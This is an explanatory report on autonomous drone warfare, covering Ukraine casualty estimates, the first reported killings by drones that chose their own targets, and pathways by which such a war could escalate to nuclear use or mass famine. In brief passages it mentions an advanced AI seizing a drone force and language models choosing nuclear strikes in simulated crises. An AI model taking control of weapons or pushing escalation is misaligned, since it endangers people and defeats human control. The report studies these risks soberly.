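# Catastrophic wars fought with autonomous drones: how they might happen, how their deaths are estimated, and how societies weigh still larger risks

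## What is an autonomous drone war, and how much of one exists today?

An autonomous drone war is an armed conflict in which uncrewed machines do most of the killing and software, rather than a pilot, decides what they attack. No such war has happened. Russia's war against Ukraine, which became a full-scale invasion in February 2022, comes closest. Drones cause most of the casualties there, but people still fly nearly all of them and choose nearly all the targets. In 2026, however, reports appeared of machines killing people without a human deciding on the final target.

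An autonomous drone war could in principle grow until it killed hundreds of millions of people. Nobody knows how likely that is, how best to estimate the death toll, or whether people who feared or lived through such a war would neglect the risk of a still larger catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Answering these questions requires distinguishing a few terms that news reports often treat as the same.

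### Drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, steered by software or by a person at a distance. Much of the killing in Ukraine is done with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots fly using video from an onboard camera.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". People still build the weapon, launch it and choose where to send it, but no person decides between launch and strike that it should hit a particular target.

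The definition is broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it includes landmines and missile-interception systems, which armies have had for decades, and arguably even attack dogs. They also consider a definition of lethal systems that a UN group of government experts agreed in 2026 too broad, because falling debris from a system that shoots only at equipment can kill someone. Britain's defence ministry used a much narrower definition in 2017. It reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then say that it had no such weapons and wanted none. The broad definition is more useful for thinking about mass killing, because the British one would exclude every machine that has so far killed on its own.

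Drones with the same capabilities can be under different degrees of human control. For example, a drone's software might classify a truck on its camera as military. If the drone has to wait for someone to approve the attack, that person is "in the loop". If it will attack in ten seconds unless someone calls it off, that person is "on the loop". If nobody is watching, or nobody can reach the drone, humans are "out of the loop". The US definition counts the drone as an autonomous weapon in the last two cases because it needs nobody's approval to attack, even if someone can override it.

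Writers often confuse the power to approve an attack with the power to stop one. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), drawing on a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes Ukrainian forces as keeping a human in the loop because operators can override the software at any time. An override is only a veto, and it is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that an enemy's software decides in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days.

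A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that nobody steers them one by one. CEPA's *Drone swarms herald an age of excitement and angst* explains that the Russian "swarms" in many news reports were just a lot of drones flying at single targets. Two specialists writing in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, also exclude a hundred drones under one operator and drones that follow a leader, and by that standard they had seen no true swarm anywhere. By a looser standard, small swarms are already in combat. The Cipher Brief relays a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used groups of three to eight AI-coordinated drones more than 100 times. An attack on the largest imaginable scale would need either far greater coordination, with thousands of drones dividing up a city among themselves, or an enormous number of drones that do not coordinate at all.

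### Casualties and deaths

Casualties are people killed or wounded, and military counts often add the missing. Headlines often misuse the word to mean deaths alone. Battle deaths are those caused directly by fighting, and some datasets count only combatants among them. Direct deaths are all deaths of soldiers and civilians from weapons. Indirect deaths are those from hunger, disease and lost services that would not have happened without the war.

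These measures can differ widely. Suppose that in a hypothetical war, weapons kill 100,000 soldiers and 50,000 civilians and wound another 350,000 people, while 450,000 more die because food, clean water and hospitals are gone.

| Measure | Invented war |
|---|---|
| Battle deaths (combatants only) | 100,000 |
| Direct deaths | 150,000 |
| Casualties | 500,000 |
| Direct and indirect deaths | 600,000 |

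All four numbers are correct, and the largest is six times the smallest. Comparing the battle deaths of one war with the total deaths of another can therefore cause a sixfold error on its own.

### What drones do in Ukraine

Seth Jones and Riley McCabe estimated in *Russian Blood and Treasure* (CSIS, 2026) that Russian forces suffered about 1.4 million casualties between February 2022 and June 2026, including 400,000 to 450,000 deaths. They estimated that Ukrainian forces suffered 525,000 to 625,000 casualties, including 125,000 to 150,000 deaths. These figures exclude civilians.

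Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, puts Russian losses at 106,000 in 2022, 253,000 in 2023, 430,000 in 2024 and 418,000 in 2025. Adding six months at the 30,000 to 34,000 a month that Jones and McCabe give for 2026 brings the total to about 1.4 million. The agreement is reassuring, though both sources may well rest on the same Ukrainian counts.

The share of casualties who died is much less certain. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, estimated that about 110,000 of the 416,550 Russian losses in 2025, or roughly a quarter, were deaths. Euromaidan Press (2026), which quotes that estimate but doubts it, estimates that potentially 26,200 of about 39,300 Russian casualties in June 2026, or two thirds, were deaths. Drones may have helped raise this share. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, told the Kyiv Independent (2026) that FPV drones often carry enough explosive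 to kill a soldier outright, and the wounded can lie for hours before anyone reaches them. Any estimate of deaths based on casualties has to assume a value for this share, and the published values differ by a factor of more than two.

Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones also vary. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of deaths and injuries on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Jones and McCabe cite estimates of over 90 percent for Russian casualties.

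Ukrainian official figures suggest where the gap comes from. The defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded by drones from January to 25 October 2026, and the monthly figures in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) average about 30,200 for the first half of the year. Dividing that average by CSIS's total of 30,000 to 34,000 casualties a month attributes 89 to 101 percent of Russian casualties to drones. A share above 100 percent is impossible, so at least one of these figures is wrong. For September, the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) instead divides the ministry's 32,739 by the Ukrainian General Staff's total of 46,230 and gets about 70 percent. Both calculations use nearly the same number of drone casualties, so most of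 the disagreement is about how many Russians were killed or wounded by other means.

The drone count also calls for some caution. Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, which encourages them to film everything but also to claim as much as they can. Officials check each claim against video, so the count is better documented than most wartime figures, but it is still one side's account of its enemy's losses. By mid-November the count had passed 320,000, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026).

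A still higher figure, over 95%, is a share of strikes rather than casualties, and many strikes hit vehicles, equipment or buildings. It comes from a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Strikes can increase without a matching increase in casualties. UA.News gives about 105,800 verified drone strikes for January and 257,264 for October, while monthly drone casualties stayed between roughly 26,000 and 34,000 through September.

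The claim that drones cause most casualties is therefore well supported, and 70 to 90 percent is a fair range, but it would be false to say the same of autonomous weapons. At a test that NPR watched outside Kyiv, a pilot flew the drone, picked the target and let go of the controls only after the software had locked on. This is the usual arrangement. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian outlet's summary of New York Times reporting, both armies have used machine vision at scale only for the end of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Pilots of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch of its military, flew 710,564 missions between September and November 2026, by the count in UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026).

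Drones are nevertheless becoming more autonomous. Jones and McCabe describe a newer Ukrainian attack drone whose software identifies targets, tells decoys from real equipment and guides the final strike. Its software therefore does more than steer the drone over the last stretch to a target a pilot has marked. According to Meduza, Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. But Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and the former adviser of the title, told a webinar that the technology for flying with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise.

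### The first killings without a human choice of target

The earliest known case took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. New Scientist made it public on 10 June 2026. According to Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Ukrainian forces switched ten drones into what the developer calls "Terminator mode", and the drones cut their communication links, searched an area and attacked what they found. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died.

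The evidence is thin because it rests on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer with an obvious interest in showing what the technology can do. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy also said the drones sent back no video, so any count of the dead must have come from another source. The company has not repeated the test, and Ukraine officially maintains that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The event is still plausible, and most later commentary treats it as fact.

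On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that no person had been controlling the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Neither it nor similar drones that came down in the city had an antenna for communicating with an operator. The investigators also found that its software held images of the terrain and the categories of object that its makers had trained it to recognise.

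The operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to find the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up beside it, before reaching the tanks. So neither the machine nor any person chose to kill these three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators selected a category of target but never a victim, which leaves it unclear whom a court could hold responsible.

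Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. The forensic findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts. New York Times reporters examined the remains of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. Still, several kinds of physical evidence support the claim, and the evidence is much stronger than in the case near Bakhmut.

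A third event is often grouped with these two but doesn't belong with them, because uncrewed machines aren't necessarily autonomous. On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and aerial drones had taken a Russian position without infantry, that the soldiers there had surrendered, and that Ukraine had lost nobody. People at a safe distance were piloting Ukraine's ground robots at the time, according to Știrile ProTV's *Pentru prima dată în istorie, roboții au capturat poziții ale armatei Rusiei* (2026). Zelenskyy gave no location, and Ivan Stupak, an analyst cited in Notizie.it's *Sistemi senza pilota in prima linea* (2026), suggested that the position may have been a minor one. The operation showed that an army can take ground without exposing its own soldiers, though not yet reliably. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*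 (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the 28 ground robots Ukraine sent in the autumn.

### Software that proposes targets

Artificial intelligence can speed up killing even when no weapon is autonomous. In the war that the United States and Israel began with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. Maven combines data from many sensors and identifies possible targets for people to judge. It reportedly helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, though many people would have been working on them at once.

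On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 156 civilians, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Truthout's *The UN and Red Cross Are Calling for Restrictions on AI Drones*. Truthout describes the strike as an apparent mix-up based on outdated data, and says President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have refused to admit US responsibility. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Palantir's software played a part. Even if it did, the missile was not an autonomous weapon in the sense defined above, because under US practice, as Small Wars Journal describes it, software may detect and rank targets but a person decides whether to attack.

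Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that this distinction is outdated, and that software which fuses sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, whatever missile or drone does the damage. Experience with human approval gives their view some support. In Gault's *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross says that people tend to trust such systems, and trust them more when tired, stressed and rushed, as soldiers usually are. Gault also reports that the Israeli military told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted the lists its Lavender system produced in Gaza.

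Officers who approve targets without thinking provide little safeguard. But they can still refuse, grow sick of the task, or receive an order to stop, and a drone out of contact cannot. This difference matters a great deal in a very large war, and defining autonomous weapons to include software that only proposes targets would hide it.

### From Ukraine to the whole of humanity

The Ukraine figures below are sums of CSIS's estimates of Russian and Ukrainian military deaths. The world war figures are common historical estimates, which vary by millions depending on how many deaths from famine and disease they include. The fourth row is an invented round number.

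| | Deaths | Share of people alive at the time |
|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine, to June 2026 (soldiers only) | 525,000–600,000 | under 0.01% |
| First World War | about 15–20 million | about 1% |
| Second World War | about 70–85 million | 3–4% |
| Imagined drone war | 300 million | 3.6% |
| Everyone | about 8.3 billion | 100% |

Roughly 130,000 soldiers a year have died in Ukraine. At that rate, killing 300 million people would take about 2,300 years. A drone war of that imagined size would have to spread to far more people, kill them far faster, or destroy what they need to survive.

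As a share of humanity, however, the imagined toll has a precedent in the Second World War. The world had about 2.3 billion people when that war began, and a war that killed the same proportion today would kill between 250 and 300 million and leave about 8 billion alive. The imagined war would kill about four times as many people as the Second World War did, and human extinction would kill about 28 times as many as the imagined war.

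## How could such a war begin and grow to hundreds of millions of deaths?

A drone war could kill hundreds of millions of people only if it drew in states able to build millions of drones and kept growing past the point where earlier wars stopped. Autonomous weapons might contribute to both by making leaders more willing to attack and small clashes harder to contain. But more frequent wars aren't necessarily larger, so the start of such a war and its growth need separate arguments.

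### Fewer soldiers at risk

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons will make wars more common. They reason that as armies replace soldiers with machines in direct combat, attackers lose fewer of their own people. Such losses do much to turn a public against a war, so with fewer of them, leaders face less political opposition when they start one.

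A country that invades a much weaker one with autonomous drones loses few soldiers, so the invasion causes little protest at home. The weaker side can't inflict serious losses on the battlefield, so it may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. If the two countries are equally powerful, their leaders might risk small clashes between machines that they would never risk with soldiers, and any of these could escalate into a broader war.

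Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They consider this optimistic, but it means their argument doesn't depend on machines malfunctioning or committing massacres. The problem gets worse as the machines get better, because better machines can replace more soldiers. As a hypothetical example, if autonomy halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

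The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. Armies are clearly replacing soldiers with machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of uncrewed machines within two years, and Chinese and Russian plans to begin large-scale automation between 2028 and 2030. The war in Ukraine has since provided much more evidence. The claim that replacing soldiers makes war politically easier is plausible, but it applies more in some countries than in others. Russia has kept attacking despite its enormous casualties in Ukraine. Sparing soldiers should matter most where the public can punish leaders for losing them.

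The final step, from a lower price to more wars, has the least support. The paper has no data showing that states with more autonomous weapons start more wars, and the weapons are probably too new for such data to exist. It relies instead on history, where dominance in a new military technology has sometimes increased small conflicts and terrorism. Recent wars don't settle the question. All sides used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, but the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that nobody has linked the decision to go to war to the usual worries about AI.

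Using uncrewed machines can also keep a crisis from escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Restraint would have been much harder if the aircraft had carried a crew. Uncrewed machines may therefore make leaders more willing to start a confrontation but less likely to retaliate for losses, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

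### Speed, over-trust and accidents

Leaders who don't want a war might still end up in one. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, argues that much of the danger from military AI comes from its effect on the chance of war between great powers. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, a summary of Ruhl's work for charitable donors, calls autonomy a "threat multiplier" because it speeds up decisions, encourages people to defer to machines, adds complexity that makes accidents more likely, and intensifies military competition.

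Fear of a faster enemy can be enough to start a war. A government that expects such an enemy to win by striking first has a reason to strike before it does. AI Frontiers compares this with Europe before 1914, when many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief hastened the war, although the new technology turned out to favour the defender. Many people now believe that AI favours whoever strikes first, and acting on this belief could start a war even if it is false.

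Faster weapons also leave leaders less time to think. Governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and decide on a response. According to AI Frontiers, manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which AI helps to steer, cut this to under ten minutes. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first few days, and American leaders had time to discard them.

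Machine advice may make hurried decisions worse. The Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, as one of four ways AI complicates decisions to go to war. Soldiers' trust in targeting software shows that this bias exists at lower levels of command. There is also reason to doubt the advice itself. In a King's College London study described by AI Frontiers, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. But these were games, and to act on such advice, a president would have to believe the machine over every adviser in the room.

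*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), the sequel to the 2024 paper, explains why such trust would often be misplaced. It focuses on brittleness, the sharp fall in performance when an AI system meets conditions unlike those in its training or testing. For example, an army might train its software on many landscapes but test it only in Europe, then find it performs badly in the tropics. Researchers have documented brittleness well in civilian AI. Because people can't easily see how the software reaches its decisions, an army might discover the fault only in combat.

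Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous patrol on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. If the other side's patrol is also autonomous, the exchange could grow before either government knows about it. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a possible "flash war". The term echoes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by almost a tenth within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but no one has the authority to stop two hostile armies. No flash war has happened, and AI Frontiers warns that rival military systems will probably meet for the first time in a real crisis, because no government will reveal its best software to test it against an enemy's.

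Competition could raise all these risks. Nobody knows how well the new weapons will work in a major war, so governments may assume they will work very well rather than risk falling behind. Their rivals see the spending and respond. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) gives an estimate that military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. Another estimate put the market at $6.3 billion in 2020, which is more than the first estimate gives for 2022. The Belfer Center paper adds that governments might seek out conflicts to test their weapons. Companies have used Ukraine as a testing ground, but Russia did not invade it for that purpose.

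Matt Lerner, in Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, writes that the prediction of catastrophically fast battlefield decisions in Ruhl's report may already have come true in the American campaign against Iran. However, those decisions were about choosing targets after the war had begun. No known case so far shows that such speed can start a war.

### Who would build a force that large?

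*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin's 2018 paper on whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, describes several situations in which somebody would build enough drones to threaten hundreds of millions of people. Even a reckless government might never build that many.

The most familiar route to a war this deadly is an arms race. Turchin estimates that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was about 100 times larger than the Soviet Union would have needed if every weapon had been certain to survive and reach its target. Planners built the extra weapons because they expected an American first strike and missile defences to destroy most of the arsenal. Drone planners also expect defences to stop most of what they launch, so they could overbuild for the same reason. That would create an enormous force that could later attack far more people than anyone had intended.

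A world war might also create such a force. Turchin imagines superpowers fighting to unite the planet under one government, which would require the winner to destroy or permanently control every possible rival. Robots could fight the war and police the conquered territory. Even without a world war, a dominant power might send robots to hunt terrorists in lawless regions, as the United States did with piloted drones in Afghanistan.

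Many smaller groups could together build a vast drone force without anyone planning it. Governments, militias and terrorists might each build drones for local wars in a world with many failed states. Autonomous drones that lost their targets could travel on or lie in wait, killing civilians far from the fighting. Turchin compares them to landmines that can move. This scenario seems the least likely to produce drones on the largest scale, because chips, motors and batteries come from factories that depend on peace and trade somewhere. Collapsing states could import drones for a while but could hardly make billions of them.

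Turchin also writes that hackers could seize an existing drone force, a mistaken command could launch it, or a more advanced AI could take it over.

Turchin thinks drones would become a global danger only if they were very cheap, defences lagged behind, and armies treated killing civilians as a legitimate strategic aim. More general AI would also have to arrive some years after the narrow software that drones need, or it would be a greater threat than the drones. Targeting software now exists, but general AI has also advanced quickly, so the gap may be short. Turchin puts the chance that drones alone cause human extinction at around 1 percent, and thinks they are much more likely to contribute to a collapse of civilisation during a world war.

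### Attrition between mass-produced forces

The simplest route to a very large death toll is a bigger version of the war in Ukraine. Two industrial powers would build drones by the tens of millions and expend them attacking each other's machines and soldiers. This could go on for years only if their factories and supply chains survived, neither side won quickly, and both governments kept sending people within range of the drones.

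The world's armed forces have too few soldiers for attrition to kill hundreds of millions. Together they have between 20 and 30 million people on active duty, and killing every one of them would cause less than a tenth of the 300 million deaths in the imagined war. Attrition could kill many more people only if governments conscripted on an unprecedented scale, or if most of the dead were civilians. If machines replaced soldiers at the front, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect, there would be even fewer soldiers to kill.

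A war between machines might be hard to end. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end." If so, a government that had destroyed thousands of enemy drones without effect might attack targets whose loss would hurt the enemy more, above all the people who build the drones and the cities they live in. Scharre may be too pessimistic, because governments have also given up when they ran out of money or weapons. But attrition is dangerous mainly because it could lead to attacks on civilians, more than because of the deaths at the front.

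### Deliberate attacks on civilians

Governments murdered millions of civilians long before drones existed, but they needed many people to take part. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people needed, and so the number who might refuse. Attackers who don't care whom they kill also avoid the hardest problem for battlefield software, which is telling enemies from friends and civilians.

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a book chapter by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), concludes that drone swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. It defines a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths, across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years.

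Maas and colleagues consider terrorists first. A terrorist group could perhaps kill many people with drones, but it would struggle to prepare its attacks unnoticed or expand them to a global scale. Attacks on shipping routes, farming regions or nuclear power plants could do far more damage than the drones themselves. But terrorists wouldn't need autonomous weapons for such attacks, and Maas and colleagues doubt that even these would cause a million deaths.

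States could build far more drones, but would have less reason to want them. Maas and colleagues discuss one estimate that a swarm attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost about $40 million. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs around $48.5 million and could kill far more people in a large city. Maas and colleagues therefore judge swarms somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. A state without access to nuclear materials might still prefer swarms because drones are easier to obtain.

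Maas and colleagues also doubted that anybody could build enough drones, citing a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 82,000 military drones over the following decade. That estimate is now badly out of date. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew that many missions about every eleven days. Many drones fly more than one mission, but reuse can't explain so large a gap. Maas and colleagues did warn that governments facing a strong enemy could expand production rapidly, and that an attack on the scale of a global catastrophe might become feasible if the entire consumer drone industry switched to weapons. Their argument from limited supply is therefore much weaker now.

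The chapter's doubts about motive still apply. The imagined war would kill 300 times as many people as the chapter's threshold. A government would have to want, or at least accept, deaths on that scale and keep attacking city after city while the victims and their allies fought back. Most governments rich enough to build the necessary force already have nuclear weapons or an ally that does, and drones would add little to their ability to destroy cities. Maas and colleagues expect armies to use swarms alongside their existing deterrents, not in place of them.

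The chapter leaves open whether drones could enable domestic repression or genocide on a catastrophic scale. This is a serious gap, because retaliation, the greatest obstacle to mass killing abroad, is less likely when a government attacks its own people. But only India, China and the United States have at least 300 million people, so a domestic massacre could hardly account for the whole imagined toll.

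### Cities cut off from food and medicine

An attacker might not need to kill most of a city's people directly. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 essay written for a national security audience, argues that enough autonomous drones could besiege a city from within. Many people would die in the initial attack, but the aftermath would be worse because survivors couldn't leave shelter to find food or a doctor, and relief workers couldn't reach them. Soldiers at the front in Ukraine already live under a similar threat, but they have training, supplies and some means of defence, which most people in a city would lack.

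The essay suggests that weaker states would want the ability to threaten a whole city with drones more than superpowers would. Most states have little reason to develop indiscriminate drones, because on a battlefield they need weapons that spare their own soldiers, and the great powers can already threaten cities with nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons are hard to spread across a whole city, and using them invites severe retaliation. A biological weapon could infect the country that released it. Drones could threaten an entire city and stay within it, so a government without nuclear weapons might see them as a usable deterrent, or supply them to terrorists.

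Some parts of this have happened. During the German siege of Leningrad from 1941 to 1944, most civilian deaths were from hunger. In Kherson, a Ukrainian city close to the front, Russian drone pilots have attacked people in the street, ambulances and vehicles bringing supplies. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry described these attacks as crimes against humanity. Many residents left, but the city kept functioning. The attacks show that drones can make ordinary movement deadly, but not that they can seal off a large city.

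To do so, they would have to remain a threat for weeks while defenders cleared streets and buildings and opened safe routes. The essay's argument depends on how long this would take, but it presents no test or model of that. If the army could reach most people within a few days, hunger would kill few of them. Going from one city to hundreds of millions of people is an even larger leap, because a siege would kill on that scale only as part of a much wider war. That war would have to either besiege many of the world's biggest cities at the same time or ruin the harvests, ports and fuel supplies that people far from any drone depend on.

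### Escalation to nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people without any more being built. The chapter by Maas and colleagues cites an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, including deaths from fallout in neutral and allied countries. Neither figure includes deaths from famine, which some climate scientists believe would follow because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, though others dispute their models.

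A drone war might lead to nuclear war in several ways. Escalation is intentional when a state knowingly uses nuclear weapons because it expects to gain from doing so. It is inadvertent when false information misleads a government, and accidental when human and technical failures cause a launch that nobody properly decided on. It is catalytic when a third party tricks two others into fighting. Artificial intelligence could contribute to all of these. In a preprint of their chapter, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six pathways:

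1. Automated decisions. Software could authorise a launch, or draw up a list of targets that nobody checks.
2. Pressure on human decisions. AI could shorten the time that leaders have to think. Even a mistaken belief that the enemy's AI is very capable could rush them.
3. Faults in surrounding systems. Nuclear forces depend on power grids, intelligence databases and vehicles for moving warheads. A failure in any of these could spread.
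4. False information. Fabricated or distorted evidence could mislead leaders during a crisis.
5. Cyberattacks. Intruders could use AI to disrupt nuclear command systems, or a government could mistake an attack on ordinary military computers for an attack on its nuclear forces.
6. Loss of confidence in retaliation. Uncrewed vessels might track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. One side might then believe that a first strike could succeed, or fear that the other side believed it.

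A drone war could most directly weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, because drones that search for ordinary targets can also watch nuclear forces, and their operators may not be able to prove which they are doing. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a state has less reason to integrate AI in dangerous ways if it trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack and strike back. Drones that weakened this trust could therefore push governments towards automation. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers automation the most serious long-term risk when it extends to nuclear command.

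A government that feared a sudden drone attack might partly automate its nuclear launches, as the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Perimeter system, once switched on in a crisis, could launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Soviet leaders accepted this because they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. AI Frontiers dismisses the idea that governments would let machines decide on a nuclear launch, arguing that political leaders don't give away the most important decision of their lives. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 to keep that decision in human hands, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is good evidence about the present, but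 it doesn't rule out a later change.

The least certain step is the decision to use nuclear weapons. No government has used them in war since 1945, despite several serious crises. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed several Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. This shows that an attack on nuclear-capable aircraft doesn't always lead to nuclear war, though another attack could end differently, especially if the drones threatened most of a country's nuclear forces at once.

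If the war escalated, nuclear explosions would cause most of the deaths. Drones would still have helped to cause those deaths, but an estimate of how many people drones can kill would be almost no help in estimating the toll.

### Loss of control over standing robotic forces

A country that kept millions of armed drones ready for use might lose control of them. Turchin points to near misses with nuclear weapons as evidence that an accidental launch is possible, and adds that hackers or an advanced AI could seize drones that a government had built for other reasons. The malicious software wouldn't have to be very intelligent, because the drones would already be able to find and kill people.

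Such a war could kill this many people only if several bad design choices came together. The force would have to be large, armed and close to population centres. A single order would have to reach most of it, and there would have to be no separate way to shut it down. No such force exists today. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, but it is a new headquarters, far short of a force of millions of armed machines that would act on one order.

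Two features of drone forces make a total loss of control unlikely. Armies use many kinds of drones with different software, so a fault or hack in one kind wouldn't necessarily affect the others. People also have to charge, repair and rearm the drones. If the drones attacked everyone, these people would flee or sabotage them, and the attack would soon weaken unless machines had taken over maintenance and supply.

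An army might choose autonomous drones that ignore radio signals after launch because they resist jamming. Such drones are also hard for an enemy to hijack, but their own side can't recall them, which makes a mistaken order more dangerous.

### An illustrative war in four stages

These routes could combine. The following invented scenario illustrates how one stage of a war might lead to the next. It isn't a forecast.

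In one scenario, two rival industrial powers patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats and aircraft. One boat fires warning shots. Software on the other side classifies them as an attack and fires back, and other machines nearby join in. By the time the two governments learn of the clash, each has lost dozens of machines but no people. Both decide that the risk of retaliating is acceptable.

Neither side wins quickly, so both convert car and electronics factories to make drones. They soon have more drones than trained pilots, and jamming cuts the links to many of the drones that have pilots. Both armies let software choose more of the targets, at first only at sea and later on land.

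The front stops moving, and each side begins to attack the factories, ports and power stations that supply the other. The workers live nearby, and many of them die. Each government responds to the latest attack by loosening its rules on what its forces may attack, until commanders treat whole districts as military targets.

As power, fuel and transport fail, water treatment stops, hospitals run out of medicine, and food no longer reaches the cities. The two powers also stop exporting grain, fertiliser and machine parts, so shortages spread to countries that took no part in the war.

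| Stage | Precedents | What has no known precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A clash | Border incidents that led to wars; false alarms in nuclear warning systems | A war that began with a machine's mistake |
| Industrial mobilisation | The Second World War; Russian and Ukrainian drone production since 2022 | A major war in which software chooses most of the targets |
| Attacks on cities | Bombing in the Second World War; Russian strikes on Ukrainian cities and power stations | Autonomous drones attacking people across a whole city |
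| Collapse of supplies | The siege of Leningrad; the Bengal famine of 1943 | A collapse caused mainly by drones, or one large enough to kill hundreds of millions |

Every stage of the hypothetical war has a partial precedent, but most real clashes never get past the first stage. When Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020, both governments kept the fighting local. The hypothetical war grows because both governments choose to continue at every stage. A ceasefire at any stage would prevent most of the deaths.

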